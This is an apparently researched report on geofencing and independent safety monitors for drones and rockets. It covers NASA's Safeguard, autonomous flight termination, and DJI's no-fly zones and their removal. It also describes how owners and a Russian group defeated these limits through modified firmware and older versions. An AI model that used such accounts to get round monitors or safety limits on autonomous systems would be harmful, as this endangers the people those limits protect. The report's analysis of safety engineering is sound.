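On August 2, 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its software should have sent it back to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010), but it flew about 37 kilometres north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. A navy spokesman told CBS News that the aircraft was about 40 miles from the capital (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*).

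The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter safely. The navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) explained that a command had apparently arrived just as the aircraft was about to begin its lost-link routine, and cancelled the routine. The sequence was rare, and the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006. Neither the command nor the routine was unusual, so testing each separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

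To address the fault it had found, the navy restricted how operators could fly the Fire Scout and developed a software fix. A separate monitor comparing the helicopter's position with the test area could have detected the departure whatever its cause.

In a more serious case in Afghanistan, operators could not regain control of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that had also failed to follow its safety procedures. The Register reported that a crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. That worked because a fighter was available and could reach the drone in time. A commander sending 200 small munitions across a river could not count on fighters to stop them.

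An emergency shut-off doesn't help if it fails along with the drone's other controls. On July 4, 2019, the pilot of the Alauda Airspeeder, a 95-kilogram demonstrator for a planned flying race car, lost control of it at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England and operated the kill switch, which had no effect. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and fell when its battery ran out. It came down 700 metres outside its designated area and about 40 metres from occupied houses, but nobody was hurt.

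The investigators made 15 recommendations, 13 of them to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), according to Silicon UK's *Drone ‘Entered Gatwick Airspace’ After Losing Control*. In one, they asked the CAA to require a detailed evaluation of any drone that relies on onboard systems to control serious risks. The CAA has since added a ten-step method to its guidance on risk assessment. Requiring evaluation seems right, because a kill switch reduces the risk of an escape on paper even if nobody has shown that it works.

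### Why a separate monitor is stronger

A monitor that runs on its own hardware can still act when the autopilot fails, unless the failure that sends the drone towards the boundary also disables the monitor.

Suppose an autopilot steers the drone out of its area on one flight in 1,000, and a monitor fails to stop it on one flight in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, a breach happens about once in a million flights. Now suppose both depend on one satellite receiver, which gives them a false position on one flight in 10,000 and so lets the drone leave its area. Breaches then happen about 100 times as often, and improving the autopilot or the monitor would prevent almost none of them.

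Safeguard is an example of a geofencing system that is truly separate from the rest of the drone. It has its own battery and position sensors and needs no information from the drone's other systems during flight. Optical isolation on its outputs keeps signals from travelling back into it. One output line warns the autopilot, which may then try to turn the drone away, and a separate termination line connects to a mechanism that can land the drone or cut its power. A failed autopilot can fail to respond to the warning, but it cannot cancel the termination.

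Young and colleagues tested this arrangement with an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. In one series of flights the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular area while Safeguard only recorded its own outputs, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew along a road at 8 metres per second towards a keep-out area above a junction. At each warning the autopilot stopped the drone, backed it away and tried the same route again, three times in all. The team then simulated an autopilot that ignored warnings, and Safeguard's termination signal made the drone land before it reached the keep-out area.

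The results support the basic design, but the team that built the system ran the tests, using multirotors that moved fairly slowly. Most of these terminations triggered a landing, to spare the test aircraft. NASA described a separate demonstration in which Safeguard shut down a drone in mid-air as it flew straight towards its objective, and the drone fell into a safety net. The team had flown near buildings to weaken the GPS signal, but fixed-wing flights and tests in wind and rugged terrain were still to come.

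Repeated attempts like those at the junction matter for an autonomous weapon because the monitor has to stop every one. If the river munition's controller keeps steering toward vehicles in the town, and the monitor has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing at each attempt, 50 attempts would give the munition nearly a 5% chance of getting through. A monitor could reduce this risk by ending the flight after several warnings, but munitions that approached the edge for harmless reasons would also be lost.

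A monitor can end flights readily only if a crash is acceptable. Dill and colleagues assumed that losing an unmanned aircraft is not a catastrophe in itself, because nobody is on board, and that the danger lies in what it hits. Cutting the power is therefore reasonable over an uninhabited field, but over a street it can cause the harm that the boundary was supposed to prevent, so the monitor has to act before the drone gets there.

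### Rockets that end their own flights

Space rockets have used such monitors under much stricter requirements. Traditionally, safety officers on the ground tracked a rocket by radar and other means, and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. An autonomous flight termination system puts the tracking and the decision on board. *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, a NASA presentation (Parker, 2019), describes a self-contained unit whose redundant processors compare data from redundant GPS and inertial sensors with rules loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit ends the flight.

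Removing the officer from the decision saves three to five seconds. A rocket travelling at two kilometres per second covers six to ten kilometres in that time, so the margins can be much smaller. People still check the weather, confirm that the unit holds the correct rules and decide whether to launch.

Commercial operators have adopted the technology, beginning with one launch company's operational flight in February 2017. NASA's version was first relied on fully in December 2019, on a flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, after eight shadow flights. It weighs less than 1.3 kilograms, and Safeguard's designers expected to shrink their device to about 230 grams. Weight alone is therefore unlikely to keep a separate monitor out of a larger loitering munition.

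Parker lists three central requirements for the rocket system: no single failure may disable it, it must not end a flight by mistake, and it must have a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that reliability by trials alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes, since 0.999 raised to the power n falls below 0.05 only when n reaches 2,995. That many test launches are not feasible, so much of the evidence has to come from testing components and analysing how they could fail. The reliability figure also does not account for someone loading the wrong boundary.

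The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. Its non-binding guidance, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), describes the kinds of rule that such a system can apply. Many concern the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Checking this point against a polygon uses the same inside-or-outside test as a drone's geofence, but applies it to a predicted position rather than the current one. Other rules cover signs of trouble such as an unusual rate of rotation or low tank pressure.

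The guidance also covers missing data, which many drone geofences handle poorly. When the system loses all tracking data, it starts a countdown and ends the flight if the data do not return in time. The countdown must be short enough that the rocket cannot reach a safety limit first. The river munition is two kilometres from the southern edge and flies at 50 metres per second, so with a margin of about 500 metres its countdown could last up to 30 seconds. Inertial navigation could extend that time, but its growing error would gradually use up the margin.

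Continuing a flight is sometimes safer than ending it. If a rocket loses its data while debris could fall on a populated area, the FAA advises waiting to end the flight until a rocket flying normally would have passed that area. A munition flying over the town toward the river would need a similar exception, which would depend on knowing roughly where it was when it lost its data.

Designers also have to decide whether the system should err towards destroying the drone unnecessarily or failing to destroy it when it should. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed rockets generally favour destroying the rocket over failing silently. With astronauts on board, a single fault must not be enough to destroy the rocket, and the system may have to delay destruction so that the crew can escape. A munition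 carries nobody, which favours erring towards destruction, but each false alarm destroys a weapon the army wanted to use.

### What a proof of the monitor covers

Another advantage of a simple monitor is that engineers can prove parts of it correct. A formal proof, with its steps checked by computer, shows that an algorithm gives the right answer for every permitted input, while testing can only sample those inputs. Safeguard correctly classified a million random points in an early test, but such a test could still miss the case where a line runs exactly through a corner.

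Dill and colleagues wrote formal specifications for Safeguard's main functions and proved many of the smaller functions inside them correct. One of these decides whether a line from the drone crosses an edge of the boundary. Proving the whole ray-casting method correct is much harder, because it probably requires the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides a plane into an inside and an outside. Mathematicians have formally proved the theorem, but the Safeguard proofs did not cover the whole method.

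The proofs also assume exact numbers, but a flight computer rounds. To check the effect, the team compared the code with its specification on 500 polygons, using 200 points for each, and checked that every point on which the two disagreed lay very close to an edge. This is good evidence that rounding moves the boundary only slightly, and the safety margin can absorb a small shift. But testing 100,000 points does not prove it, and people compared the code with the specification by eye.

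A proof of the inside-or-outside test covers only that test. Engineers have to use other evidence, such as data checks and flight tests, to show that the stored corners match the area the commander approved, that the margin is wide enough for the day's wind, and that the termination mechanism will work.

The proof's most important assumption is that the position is true, so it offers no protection against spoofing. Dill and colleagues designed Safeguard to accept a second, independent source of position so that it would depend less on satellites. In their tests, they used a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. Such a network is practical around a test site or a power plant, but an army would struggle to install one on an enemy-held riverbank.

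## How DJI's no-fly zones worked and why DJI stopped enforcing them

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013 and enforced them for about a decade. Between January 2024 and early 2026, it turned almost all of them into warnings that pilots can dismiss. American law had never required the zones, but they mattered because so many people fly DJI drones. One estimate puts the company's share of the global consumer market at 90%, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

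### How the zones worked

DJI stored its zones in a database on each drone, and the pilot's app downloaded changes to it. By 2018 the database held four types of zone. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes them, based on DJI's public guide.

| Zone | Effect on the flight | Who could lift the block |
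|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message only | There was no block |
| Enhanced Warning | A message and a block | The pilot, in the app |
| Authorization | A message and a block | The pilot, with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | A message and a block | DJI, on application |

Drones could not take off inside Restricted Zones, which were the actual no-fly zones. A drone approaching a zone slowed down and hovered at the edge, and one that got inside landed automatically. During that landing the pilot could steer sideways but not climb, which left some chance of avoiding people or water.

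DJI's drones could not fly at all within a circle around an airport, the size of which depended on the airport. Outside the circle, DJI set a ceiling that started at 20 metres and rose at 15 degrees, out to about a mile. A drone d metres from the circle could therefore climb to 20 + d tan 15° metres, or about 154 metres when d is 500. American rules already keep most small drones below 400 feet (122 metres), a height DJI's ceiling reached 380 metres from the circle. Beyond that distance, the ceiling did not further restrict pilots who obeyed the American limit.

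Pilots with a good reason to fly in an Authorization Zone could unlock it themselves by verifying an account with a phone number and a credit card (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*). Verification discouraged casual use and left a record, but it did not prove that the flight was legal. For a Restricted Zone, the pilot had to apply to DJI, wait for someone to review the request, and then load an unlocking licence.

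The zones depended on DJI's map, which was sometimes inaccurate or out of date. Near three heliports in downtown Tampa, Wallace and colleagues found that DJI had not always centred its warning circles on the landing pads, so a drone and a helicopter could get close before the drone's pilot saw any message. Temporary restrictions, such as those over a wildfire, reached a drone only if its pilot had connected to the internet before the flight.

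### From the White House to Mosul and Ukraine

On January 26, 2015, a DJI Phantom crashed on the grounds of the White House. DJI soon announced that its drones' motors would not start within a 15-mile radius of Washington. Schneier (2015), in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, compared this to digital rights management, the software locks that media companies put on films and music, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. Some of his readers replied that the zone was meant for pilots who did not know the rules, and that it could work well enough for them. Some owners did learn to remove the limits, but most people who bought a camera drone probably never tried.

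That August, small drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but it stalled. In November DJI added live data on temporary restrictions and let pilots unlock some zones themselves. Leswing suggested that the industry's voluntary measures might make the bill unnecessary.

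In February 2017, after Islamic State (ISIS) fighters had been strapping improvised bombs to commercial drones, DJI quietly added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Kevin Finisterre, an analyst at the security company Department 13, spotted them in an app update. Two zones that went live on February 27 covered all of Mosul, where Iraqi troops were mounting an American-backed offensive, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists*.

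DJI did not comment at the time, and there seem to be no public figures on how many flights these zones stopped. The zones had no effect on drones that ISIS built from parts, and a skilled programmer could probably have bypassed them on a DJI model. It was unclear whether they would hamper the Iraqi forces, who were operating over the same city.

In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian vice prime minister, asked DJI to block every product bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon, along with any product flying in Ukraine that came from abroad. In its reply, which DroneXL published with his letter, DJI offered to set up a geofence across Ukraine if the government formally requested one, but said it would apply to all DJI drones there, "no matter who is flying them". The company also warned that the geofence would not take effect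 on a drone unless its user connected to the internet to update it.

A no-fly zone could not block one army's drones without blocking the other's, because both were flying over the same ground. Vice's *DJI Has the Power to Control Where Drones Can Fly* reports that, according to Ukrainian politicians, both sides used DJI drones. A nationwide zone would have grounded every Ukrainian scout drone that received the update, while Russian drones without the update could still have flown. To block only one side, DJI would have needed to know who was flying each drone, but it told Fedorov that it could not identify users or verify their locations.

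Missing updates weakened DJI's no-fly zones because its drones could, by default, fly anywhere the database did not forbid. A drone without the latest update could still fly in any zone added in that update.

### Why DJI changed the zones to warnings

DJI began the change in January 2024 with the United Kingdom and several EU countries whose digital maps met existing technical standards, including Belgium, Germany and France (DJI, 2025). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. The remaining EU countries switched in January 2025, as did the United States on January 13. Restricted Zones became Enhanced Warning Zones, and in the United States DJI replaced its own map with data from the FAA. Pilots had to connect the app and accept an update to get the new system.

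On November 17, 2025, DJI extended the change to "all remaining international markets" and said it would retire its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). That phrase probably excludes mainland China, where electronic fences are mandatory, although DroneXL's *DJI Gives Pilots Full Airspace Control. The World Holds Its Breath* (2025) reported the change as the end of geofencing worldwide.

DJI defended the American change in a blog post a few days after announcing it. It argued mainly that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and in more than ten years had chosen not to require geofencing. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it does not require geofencing from manufacturers. DJI also described the system as a tool for education rather than enforcement. That description is hard to reconcile with drones that would not take off, or with DJI's 2015 statement that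 its drones would stay out of sensitive locations by default.

DJI's practical complaint was that the FAA's automated service, LAANC, could approve flights near many airports almost instantly, but pilots with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. Some of those waiting were public safety agencies on life-saving work. DJI also pointed out that it had based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match the FAA's map, so pilots could get conflicting answers about whether they could fly near the same airport.

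DJI could have fixed these problems without giving up the block. Loading the FAA's map, which it did anyway, removed most of the mismatch. Letting its drones accept a LAANC approval as an unlocking code would have removed much of the delay. Only the argument about responsibility supports having no block at all, and its strength depends on how many pilots will read and obey a warning.

Some critics suspected a political motive, because the US Department of Commerce had taken a step towards banning DJI drones ten days earlier. Moore reported both the suspicion and DJI's denial in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. The timetable supports the denial, because DJI had begun making the change in Europe a year before and later made it in countries that had no such dispute with the company.

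Brendan Schulman, who once ran DJI's policy department, criticized the change more strongly, writing that there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, especially among pilots who knew little about airspace, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that the team had dozens of times watched someone inside restricted airspace switch a DJI drone off and on, trying to work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before the drone took off. The same writer stressed that a pilot could always get past the zones with a few extra steps, so what police lost when DJI stopped enforcing them was mainly time.

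### The collision over Los Angeles

The debate became heated because of an accident four days before the American change. On January 9, 2025, a man launched a small DJI drone from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2.5 kilometres towards the fire, lost sight of it, and hit a firefighting aircraft carrying two crew members. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) reports a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing. The aircraft landed safely but had to stop fighting the fire, and the repairs cost at least $65,169.

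DJI's critics cited the collision as a warning of what unrestricted drones could do, although DJI was still enforcing its zones that day. The pilot's lawyers told Courthouse News that he had relied on the geofence and it had failed. Moore suggested that the geofence may have been irrelevant, because the aircraft's path appeared to avoid the temporary restrictions in force at the time. The Justice Department said only that restrictions prohibited drone flights near the fires. Even a working geofence would not have prevented a collision outside the restricted area. If the collision happened inside it, the drone may never have downloaded the new zone.

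The drone weighed less than 250 grams, and pilots can switch off identification broadcasts on such light models, so investigators could not rely on a broadcast to find its pilot. DJI's older zones had also covered these models, so when DJI stopped enforcing the zones, it removed a restriction from the drones that are hardest to trace.

### How many flights the zones stopped

The most direct measurement comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues ran an AeroScope for 19 days in February and March 2018. An AeroScope is a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between the company's drones and their controllers. Of the 258 usable detections, which came from 77 drones, none was in a Restricted Zone, two were in Authorization Zones, and half (129) were in Enhanced Warning Zones. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing deters pilots only if it restricts flights as well as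 warning about them.

This is weak evidence of what would happen after 2025, even though DJI later moved its no-fly zones to the same Enhanced Warning category. Many of the pilots who dismissed a warning may have been flying legally. Only two flights appeared to enter the controlled airspace that reaches down to the ground around Tampa's main airport, while more than 60 detections were near a small airport in uncontrolled airspace.

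The count of zero also doesn't measure how many people the block stopped from flying in the Restricted Zones. Perhaps a dozen tried and gave up, or nobody wanted to fly there during those 19 days. The sample is also small, so the zero could be due to chance. If 1% of all flights entered Restricted Zones, 258 independent detections would include none of those flights about 7% of the time (0.99^258 ≈ 0.07). The detections came from only 77 drones, so they are not independent, and chance could play a larger part.

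Wallace's team also tracked drones at Daytona Beach, where several came within a nautical mile of the airport. AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* reports that DJI's geofence may have prevented two of them from flying, but the team could not determine why it allowed the others. One drone was at 90 feet, within a quarter of a mile of the approach path, seconds away from a landing aircraft. Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* reports that researchers could match only 19 flights, or 7%, in a 30-day sample from 2019 to automated FAA approvals. Many pilots were evidently flying near the airport without that approval while the zones were still in force.

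The shape of the zones may explain part of this. Researchers examined nearly 460,000 drone flights around Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport from August 2018 to July 2021 and found 24 cases, about one per 19,000 flights, in which a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. Most happened within 1.5 miles of a runway approach or departure zone, according to General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023). The researchers recommended extending the exclusion zones at the ends of high-risk runways from about 1 mile to 3.5 miles.

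Wallace and colleagues calculated that an aircraft on a standard three-degree approach to the small Tampa airport is only about 387 feet up when it is 1.4 miles from the runway. A drone can fly at that height without exceeding the legal limit of 400 feet, and DJI's sloping ceiling did not extend that far out. Stricter enforcement would not have kept drones out of the aircraft's path there, because the zone was badly shaped.

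The most recent large American study ended just before DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones. For *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), Wallace, Rice and colleagues collected drones' identification broadcasts near several airports from November 2023 to November 2024. In Terre Haute, Indiana, they tracked one flight from a fast-food restaurant over a federal prison and a county jail, although DJI's no-fly zones typically covered prisons. They predicted that removing the zones would increase incursions at airports, prisons and other protected sites. This is plausible, but they had no data from after the change to test it.

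### Incursions before and after January 2025

Reports of drones near US airports rose in the quarter when DJI lifted its blocks, but the increase did not last. The FAA received 327 reports in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025, an increase of 26%, according to Drone Industry Review (2025). DJI lifted the blocks in the second week of January 2025. Reports fell to 320 in the first quarter of 2026, which makes the change a less obvious cause of the rise than it first appeared. The spring figures barely changed. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 617 reports for April to June 2025 and 601 for the same months of 2026.

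The near doubling in Magill's title is mostly seasonal, since people fly more in warm weather. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier shows no sign of a lasting rise. If switching to warnings had let many more careless pilots into airport airspace, the effect should have grown through 2025 as more of them installed the update.

However, these figures don't rule out a smaller effect, or an effect at sites other than airports. The FAA counts reports from pilots, police and the public, so it misses drones that nobody sees, and some of the reports are mistaken. In June 2026 an airliner's crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of one. Days later a pilot approaching John F. Kennedy Airport reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

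Even when the drone is real, sighting reports are poor evidence of DJI's role. An airline pilot who glimpses a quadcopter for a second can rarely identify its maker and cannot know whether its owner had installed the update that removed the blocks. Some drones still had the blocks long after January 2025 because their owners had not updated the app, and others had lost them years earlier through altered firmware.

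Counts from other places have similar problems. Dedrone, which runs a drone detection network, recorded more than 12,600 violations of restricted airspace around American events in 2024, 8% more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI's Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL*. Early figures for 2025 were higher again, but violations were already rising before DJI changed anything, so the increase is weak evidence that DJI's change had an effect.

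Drone sightings over US wildfires rose sharply in 2025, but most came from two fires beside Los Angeles that began before DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones. *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports that the US Forest Service documented 218 sightings over active fires that year, against 125 in the previous seven years combined. The two Los Angeles fires accounted for 184 of the 218. The other 34 still exceed the earlier average of about 18 a year. That increase could reflect the end of DJI's blocks, a busier fire season or closer attention after the collision.

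Europe is a better test because DJI made the change at different times in different countries. Researchers could compare DJI flights inside former Restricted Zones in Germany, where the change came in January 2024, with those in a country where it came a year later. They could use flights by other makers' drones to estimate how much of any difference came from a general growth in flying. Apparently nobody has published such a comparison. DJI wrote that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures in its post.

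### What regulators require in late 2026

The United States relies on identifying pilots and punishing violations. Under the Remote ID rule, most drones must broadcast an identification signal, which DJI compares to a licence plate and police can pick up with a receiver. The FAA can then suspend or revoke a pilot's licence, and it revoked one over a flight in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago in September 2025.

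Wallace, Rice and colleagues found that their receivers had a limited range and that most of the flights they recorded lasted less than five minutes, so police may have little time to reach a pilot even when they pick up the signal. An army could hardly use this approach for a munition, because a weapon that broadcasts its position helps the enemy shoot it down, and punishing someone afterwards does not protect the people it has already hit.

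The European Union requires several classes of drone to have geo-awareness, a function that can load official zone data and warn the pilot of a possible breach but does not have to stop the drone. The drone must also alert the pilot when its positioning is too poor for the function to work, a warning DJI's database could not give by itself. ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023) is a draft standard for showing that a drone meets these requirements. In Britain and the EU, DJI replaced its own zones with data from national aviation authorities, according to heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*.

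European standards bodies have also addressed geocaging, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2025) sets out how to verify it, and related standards cover the equipment that ends a flight. Geocaging is closer than no-fly zones to what a commander would want from a loitering munition, because the operator defines one permitted area for each flight and the drone does not need a complete, current map of every prohibited area.

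China has gone furthest towards making geofencing compulsory. Its first mandatory national standard for civilian drones includes technical requirements for electronic fences, according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023). Since June 1, 2024, the standard has applied to micro, light and small drones, but not to model aircraft.

Chinese regulators combine geofencing with checks on the owner. A DJI drone bought and activated since January 2024 will not take off normally in mainland China until its owner has registered it under a real name, according to DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024). Two national standards took effect on May 1, 2026. One requires every new drone to stay inoperable until its owner activates it, and the other requires drones to continuously transmit their identity, location and speed, according to Xinhua's *China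 announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). Drones already in service have until May 1, 2029, to comply fully with the identification standard, and some can do so before then with add-on modules, as described in ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*.

Drone violations in China were still rising in December 2025, a year and a half after the mandatory fence standard took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025). Growth in the number of drones may account for much of the increase, and older, home-built and altered drones can fly without a working fence.

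## How owners removed the limits from their own drones

Some owners removed the no-fly zones from their drones while DJI still enforced them. A software limit is hardest to protect against an owner, who has the drone on a desk and unlimited time. A spoofer may get only one attempt, during a flight, but an owner can ruin one or two drones while learning how to change the next, and can also disconnect a separate monitor.

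The owner also decides which updates to install. DJI called its 2015 update for the Washington no-fly zone mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) reported that most owners would not be forced to install it. Few owners need any skill, because one capable person can find a way into the drone and sell it to thousands of others. To prevent this, the maker has to close every way into a drone that it no longer holds.

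### The comparison with copy protection

In 2015, Bruce Schneier compared no-fly zones to digital rights management, pointing to a weakness they share. A film company that sells a locked disc must let the buyer's player unlock it, so the buyer has everything needed to defeat the lock. A drone's owner likewise has the list of zones, the program that reads it and the motors the program controls.

Schneier returned to the problem that December in *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things* (2015), a response to Doctorow's essay on self-driving cars. He accepted that society will want some machines to stop their owners from making certain changes. The known method is digital rights management, which he said does not work and creates new security holes when companies try it. In 1999, he had co-written a paper on the same problem in smart cards.

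The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, conceded that there were reasons to restrict flights over Washington, but objected that a drone's maker could add or remove features without the owner's agreement or even knowledge (EFF, 2015). This objection gives even owners who have no wish to fly near an airport a reason to remove the limit.

Another objection to the comparison with copy protection is that removing the limits from one drone doesn't remove them from any others. Once one person removes the copy protection from a film, everyone can watch the unlocked copy, so the protection has to withstand the most skilled attacker. Drone owners can share a method, but each has to apply it to their own drone and risk damaging it. If one owner in 50 does so, the zones still restrain the other 49.

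Carelessness seems to be common. The U.S. Forest Service describes pilots who fly into closed airspace over wildfires as "criminal, careless or clueless". During the 2026 World Cup, the FBI detected about 1,600 drones around the American venues and seized more than 700 (Putman, 2026, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*). Law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald that the pilots cited in the tournament's early weeks were hobbyists who seemed to mean no harm.

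These pilots are weak evidence of how many people modify their drones, because DJI had stopped enforcing its American zones by then, so most of the pilots had no block to remove. The counts may also miss modified drones more often than ordinary ones, since some modifications switch off the signals that detectors pick up.

One of Schneier's readers defended the Washington zone on different grounds. If ordinary drones could not take off there, guards who saw one in the air could assume its pilot meant harm and respond without having to guess. That assumption is risky, because a drone without the latest update could also take off. But a removed limit can still be useful evidence after an incident.

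In November 2024, detection systems at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California picked up a drone that flew for nearly an hour and climbed almost a mile, according to the Justice Department's *Northern California Man Arrested for Allegedly Flying Drone Over and Photographing Vandenberg* (2024). Security staff found the pilot in a park next to the base with the drone inside his jacket. He admitted installing software that overrode its height limit and received a four-month sentence, as Brading reported in *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*. The override made it hard to present the flight as an accident.

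### The contest of 2017

Relations between DJI and some of its customers broke down in May 2017, when the company announced that owners would have to activate their drones after the next firmware update. Under the terms quoted by Murison (2017) in *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy*, an updated drone that its owner had not activated would lose live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. On that wording, owners could avoid the penalty by keeping the old firmware, which gave them a reason to skip a safety update.

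Murison found two groups of unhappy customers. Some believed that DJI had no right to control a product after selling it, and that obeying the law was a matter between the pilot and the government. Others were commercial pilots whose drones would not fly in front of clients. Kevin Finisterre, the analyst who had spotted the zones over Iraq and Syria, belonged partly to the second group. He had permission to fly in his local no-fly zone, but DJI's limits still blocked him, and he complained that the company took weeks to answer unlock requests or never answered them. Brendan Schulman, then DJI's head of policy, replied that the company processed most of them within a few days and could unlock a fire department's whole district in advance.

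By June, Russian sellers were offering ready-made modifications, one of them for $200, and hobbyists were sharing their own. DJI acknowledged reports that people had altered flight settings to get around its safety features, including the no-fly zones. It issued an update to fix this, which SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017) covered on July 9. It also removed the vulnerable versions from its servers and automatically updated drones that were running them. The company said it would release further fixes without announcing them, and warned that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications.

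Murison reported in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (August 1, 2017) that modifiers were avoiding the update by using older versions of the firmware, which were still widely available. One modifier said that the update had come out weeks earlier and that nobody in the group cared.

A software fix protects a drone only while the drone is running it. To make the fix permanent, the maker has to stop owners from reinstalling older software, which removes another choice and annoys more of them. Finisterre called this an arms race that DJI had started with its own customers. He wanted the company either to enforce its zones properly or to give up. It eventually gave up, but more because of regulators than because of him.

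It is unclear how many owners modified their drones. Schulman said "a very small minority" of customers did. That is plausible, partly because modifying a drone put its warranty at risk, though DJI had an obvious interest in saying so.

### What a security study found in 2023

DJI's later drones were harder to modify. Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested five DJI devices for their 2023 paper, *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*. The devices were the Mini 2, Mavic Air 2, Mavic 2 and Mavic 3 drones, and a remote control that works with several of them. The researchers found 16 vulnerabilities across four of the five devices, with severities from low to critical. They concluded that DJI's protections made analysis harder but not impossible.

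One attacker the team considered had physical access to the drone and wanted to switch off its no-fly zones or other limits. That attacker could be the drone's owner or a thief. The team gained full control of the system on two drones and the remote control. Someone with that control can often change or stop other programs on the device, so the team wrote that it "paves the way" to disabling safeguards.

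The paper shows that a drone could be flown through a no-fly zone, but it does not report such a flight. Ruhr University Bochum's press release, *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, went further and said that the protections around airports and prisons could be overridden. It also said that all four drone models had vulnerabilities, although the paper's results list none for the Mavic 2.

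The researchers told DJI about the flaws before publishing, and DJI fixed all of them. This protects pilots from outside attackers, but it does much less to stop owners who want to remove the limits, because they can choose not to install the fixes.

But an owner who keeps old firmware to avoid a limit also keeps all its other flaws, including those that a stranger could use. In August 2026, for example, the US government's National Vulnerability Database listed another flaw, which affected 16 DJI models and which only a firmware update could fix (NVD's *CVE-2026-78306* lists the models). Schneier's warning that locks against owners create security problems applies here indirectly, because the lock gives some owners a reason to stop updating.

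### Russia's "1001" firmware

In the war in Ukraine, removing limits was no longer the work of hobbyists modifying one drone at a time. Both armies depend on DJI drones, which they buy through third parties because the company has stopped selling to either country. Demand has kept growing, and Ukraine's defence ministry ordered a record number of DJI and similar drones in January and February 2026, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has contracted a record volume of Mavic, Autel* (2026).

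In the summer of 2023, a Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released the first version of its "1001" firmware for the Mavic 3. Versions for other DJI models followed. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity researcher, describes the firmware in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. The firmware, which could not be uninstalled, removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and let the drone fly without satellite navigation. It also switched off the identification signal that DJI's AeroScope receivers pick up, which may have mattered more to soldiers than removing the no-fly zones.

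The group did not publish the firmware. A soldier or supplier had to bring the drone to a service centre, where staff installed the software from a laptop supplied by the group. By August 2024 there were more than 400 of these centres, some close to the front. Shakirov thinks the group chose this method to keep the firmware away from civilians and the Ukrainian army. There have been occasional reports of leaked copies.

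The group claimed 90,000 modified drones by early August 2024, an average of 7,500 a month. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, doubted the figure, and DroneXL (2024) pointed out that nobody could check it independently. The group's claim rose to 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May.

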